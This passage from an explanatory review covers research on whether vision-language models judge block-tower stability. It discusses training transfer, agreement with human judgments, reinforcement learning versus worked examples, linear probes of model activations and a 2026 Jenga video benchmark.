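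The trained models handled a change in appearance less well than a change in height. The larger model trained on small synthetic towers did better than chance on real wooden towers only when the towers had four blocks, and the trained models did worse than chance on some sizes.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained models to judge whether removing the red block from a pyramid would make any other block fall. In the smallest pyramid, one block sits on two others, and the red block is always one of the bottom two. Removing it leaves the top block resting on a single block, so the model has to judge whether a two-block tower would stand. Yet training on pyramids didn't make models better at judging towers, or vice versa. A model trained on a mixture of both could do both, so limited capacity doesn't explain the lack of transfer.

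### Learning from people's answers

For comparison with people, the researchers used a form of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two judges' accuracies, so it shows whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the towers and a person about 65%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on

0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59

or 59% of the towers. A kappa of 0.17 would then mean that they agree on about 66%, and a kappa of 0.35 that they agree on about 73%.

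The model trained on true outcomes agreed with individual people at an average kappa of 0.17 on the synthetic towers. A model trained on people's answers, which were right only 63.5% of the time, reached 0.35. On the wooden towers, the kappas were 0.10 and 0.31. The model trained on people's answers also predicted more accurately whether the wooden towers would fall.

The researchers don't explain this result. Perhaps people's answers depend on features that are easy to see in any picture, such as a large overhang, whereas details peculiar to the synthetic scenes also help predict the true outcomes. People's wrong answers may also have kept the model from fitting those details too closely. Accuracy and human-likeness improved together here, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with noise. Neither improvement carried over to the pyramids, where the model's kappa with people was −0.01.

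### Rewarding right answers

A model can be fine-tuned by showing it the correct answer or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for finding the answer itself. Han and colleagues used both methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first trained it on 3,000 worked examples, with reasoning written by o4-mini, and then rewarded it mainly for correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ShapeStacks, on flat towers simulated in two dimensions, and on the "support" scenes from Physion.

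| Training | ShapeStacks | Flat towers | Physion stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 51.0 | 50.4 |
| Worked examples only (ShapeStacks) | 52.4 | 59.0 | 49.3 |
| Rewards only (ShapeStacks) | 74.5 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Both (ShapeStacks) | 77.1 | 65.8 | 50.9 |
| Both (flat towers) | 61.3 | 91.8 | 52.2 |

A small model trained with both worked examples and rewards scored within a point of the human experts and well above o3. Most of the gain on ShapeStacks came from the rewards, but training with rewards alone barely improved the model's performance on flat towers. Worked examples alone made little difference on ShapeStacks, yet the model needed them to transfer what it had learned. Perhaps a written procedure, such as comparing the centre of mass with the edge of the support, applies more widely than what a model learns from rewards. No version did much better than chance on the Physion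 stacks, which look different and move.

### Judging a tower and repairing one

People learn about towers partly by building them, and many psychologists think children learn physics by acting on objects and seeing what happens. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is an attempt to test this idea on models. Several researchers who ran the 2025 fine-tuning study also worked on it.

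The experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B and towers of two to four cubes, perfectly stacked except for one cube. In the judging task, the top cube was off centre and the model had to say whether the tower was stable. In the first repair task, the model saw the same towers and answered with a number that moved the top cube left or right. In the second, the loose cube lay on the floor beside the tower, and the model had to give a number that would bring it into line. A repair earned up to 20 points, with all 20 for a perfectly centred cube and a slightly negative score for an unstable result.

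For each task, the researchers trained one model on the best answers and another by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning model produced 16 answers to each picture, a program scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the average for that picture more likely. Each cell gives the reinforcement learning result first, then the result of training on the best answers.

| Trained to | Judge synthetic towers | Judge real wooden towers | Move the top cube (out of 20) |
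|---|---|---|---|
| Judge towers | 94.3% / 96.9% | 60% / 59% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Move the top cube | 78.8% / 62.4% | 57% / 53% | 20.0 / 20.0 |
| Move the cube from the floor | 50.3% / 59.6% | 52% / 55% | 0.0 / −0.1 |

The models nearly mastered the tasks they had trained on but did much worse on everything else. The model that could centre the top cube perfectly scored slightly below zero when the cube was on the floor, although it only had to give a larger number. On real towers, the models that judged stability were right on about 60 of 100 photographs. That sample is too small to distinguish their accuracy clearly from guessing or from the human average of 65.6%.

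The scores of 10.6 and 12.2 for moving the top cube are weak evidence of partial success, because a model can earn points on this task without repairing any tower. A model that always left the cube where it was would earn about 9 points on average, assuming that half the towers already stand, the offsets are spread evenly up to one cube width, and the scoring formula measures distance in cube widths.

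One result does favour reinforcement learning. The model that had learned to move the top cube by trial and error judged 78.8% of the towers correctly, compared with 62.4% for the model trained on the best answers. With 10,000 test pictures, that gap is too large to be chance variation between pictures. But the untrained model was already better than chance at this task, and the advantage didn't hold for other models. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, training on the best answers carried over somewhat to this task, while reinforcement learning didn't. The researchers conclude that interaction gave no reliable benefit.

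This kind of training may not count as interaction, because the model gives one answer, receives a score and never sees the resulting tower. The researchers therefore tried a version with three pictures, in which the model saw the effects of two earlier moves before choosing its own. It learned this task well but couldn't do the one-picture version. A child stacking blocks gets far richer feedback than either version provides, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the idea that inspired it.

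Other tests require a machine to build a whole structure. In *PhyBlock*, a 2025 benchmark, vision-language models plan how to assemble a structure from blocks and answer questions about the blocks. In *BuilderBench*, also from 2025, an agent controls a simulated robot and has to build structures it didn't see in training. Such tests come closer to what a robot needs, but they are harder to interpret as tests of stability. A structure can collapse because the plan was wrong or the robot placed a block clumsily, and a builder who centres every block can succeed without knowing how far a block could safely stick out.

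### Reading stability from a model's activations

A model that answers badly might still contain the right information. When a model processes a picture, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The 2026 study used these activations to train linear probes, simple classifiers like the one that Conwell and colleagues added to their image networks, to predict whether the tower is stable. It used 600 pictures and tested each probe on pictures it hadn't been trained on.

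The probes distinguished stable towers from unstable ones at every layer, far more accurately than the untrained model's own answers did. They also predicted how far the top cube was displaced. Neither kind of training changed these results much. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* describes the gap as a difference between competence and performance, because the models have the information they need to solve the task but don't use it reliably.

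Competence may be too strong a word, since part of the skill comes from the probes, which learned from labelled towers. Stability is also very easy to read from these pictures, because the cubes are all the same size, the camera never moves, and only the top cube is out of place. The top cube covers a spot exactly one cube width to the side of the tower's centre only if it is off centre by more than half its width. Checking two such spots at the top cube's height, one on each side, is therefore enough to classify a tower. The researchers themselves suspect a shortcut of this kind. The activations may therefore contain only the cube's position, from which the probe infers stability.

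Training the same probe on the raw pixels would help to settle this. If it did equally well, the model's processing would have added nothing. Harder towers would be even more informative, such as the four-cube staircase that collapses although every cube looks supported. No single spot in the picture shows that the tower will fall, so a probe could succeed only if the activations reflected the combined weight of several cubes. Researchers could also alter the activations in the direction that the probe associates with instability and see whether the model's answer changes. If it didn't, the model wouldn't be using that information to answer, even if a probe could read it accurately.

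The gap shows that, at least for these simple pictures, the visual part of the model still encodes where the top cube is, so a loss of that information can't explain the poor answers. The failure must occur between encoding the position and answering the question. Training can fix this quickly, since the judging models reached about 95%, but the fix seems to be specific to one set of pictures and one type of answer.

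Another experiment suggests that the models learned a little more than their scores show. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model that had learned to move the top cube but couldn't judge towers, up to 100 training steps on judging. It learned faster than a model without the earlier training, partly because it already knew how to format an answer, but a difference remained after the other model had also learned the format. After 100 steps, the versions originally trained on the best answers were right 78% to 84% of the time, and those originally trained with reinforcement learning were right 59% to 75% of the time.

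### Jenga videos in 2026

Li, Liu and colleagues tested newer, much larger models on a related task in *ViSTR-Bench* (July 2026), a collection of 1,340 questions about videos. The collection includes 117 videos they filmed of a hand pulling a block from a Jenga tower. Each of these videos stops before the outcome is visible, and the question is whether the tower will stay stable once the block is out. Some models can "think", or work through a problem before answering.

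| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 65.0% |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% |

The best model was right about 79 videos, three more than it would have got by always giving the more common answer. Four other models scored exactly 65.0%, so they probably gave that answer every time. Eleven scored exactly 35.0%, the score for always giving the less common answer.

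Even the differences between the leading models may have little to do with physics. A model that ignored the videos and gave the more common answer a fraction q of the time would be right in 0.35 + 0.30q of cases. It would match Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42.7% if q were about a quarter, and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking if q were 1. Gemini's score can't have depended much on what the videos showed, because it scored 43.6% when Li and colleagues gave it the question without any pictures. A prompt listing the steps to reason through raised its score to 58.1%, still below the simple baseline.

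People did far better here than on still pictures of towers, where they were usually right about two-thirds of the time. Video helps, since a block that slides out easily probably isn't carrying much weight. Li and colleagues also kept only clips with a clear answer, and cut each one at a point where a human viewer could still judge with confidence. This removed most of the cases that people get wrong, much as Mitko and Fischer's pilot study did for their falling towers. The best model therefore scored 27 points below people on cases that people find easy. The gap could be much smaller, or even reversed, on the delicately balanced towers that mislead people.

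These scores are for the models of early 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since. Li and colleagues plan to keep half of their questions private and test new models on them, which should make it harder for a model to score well by having seen the answers in training.
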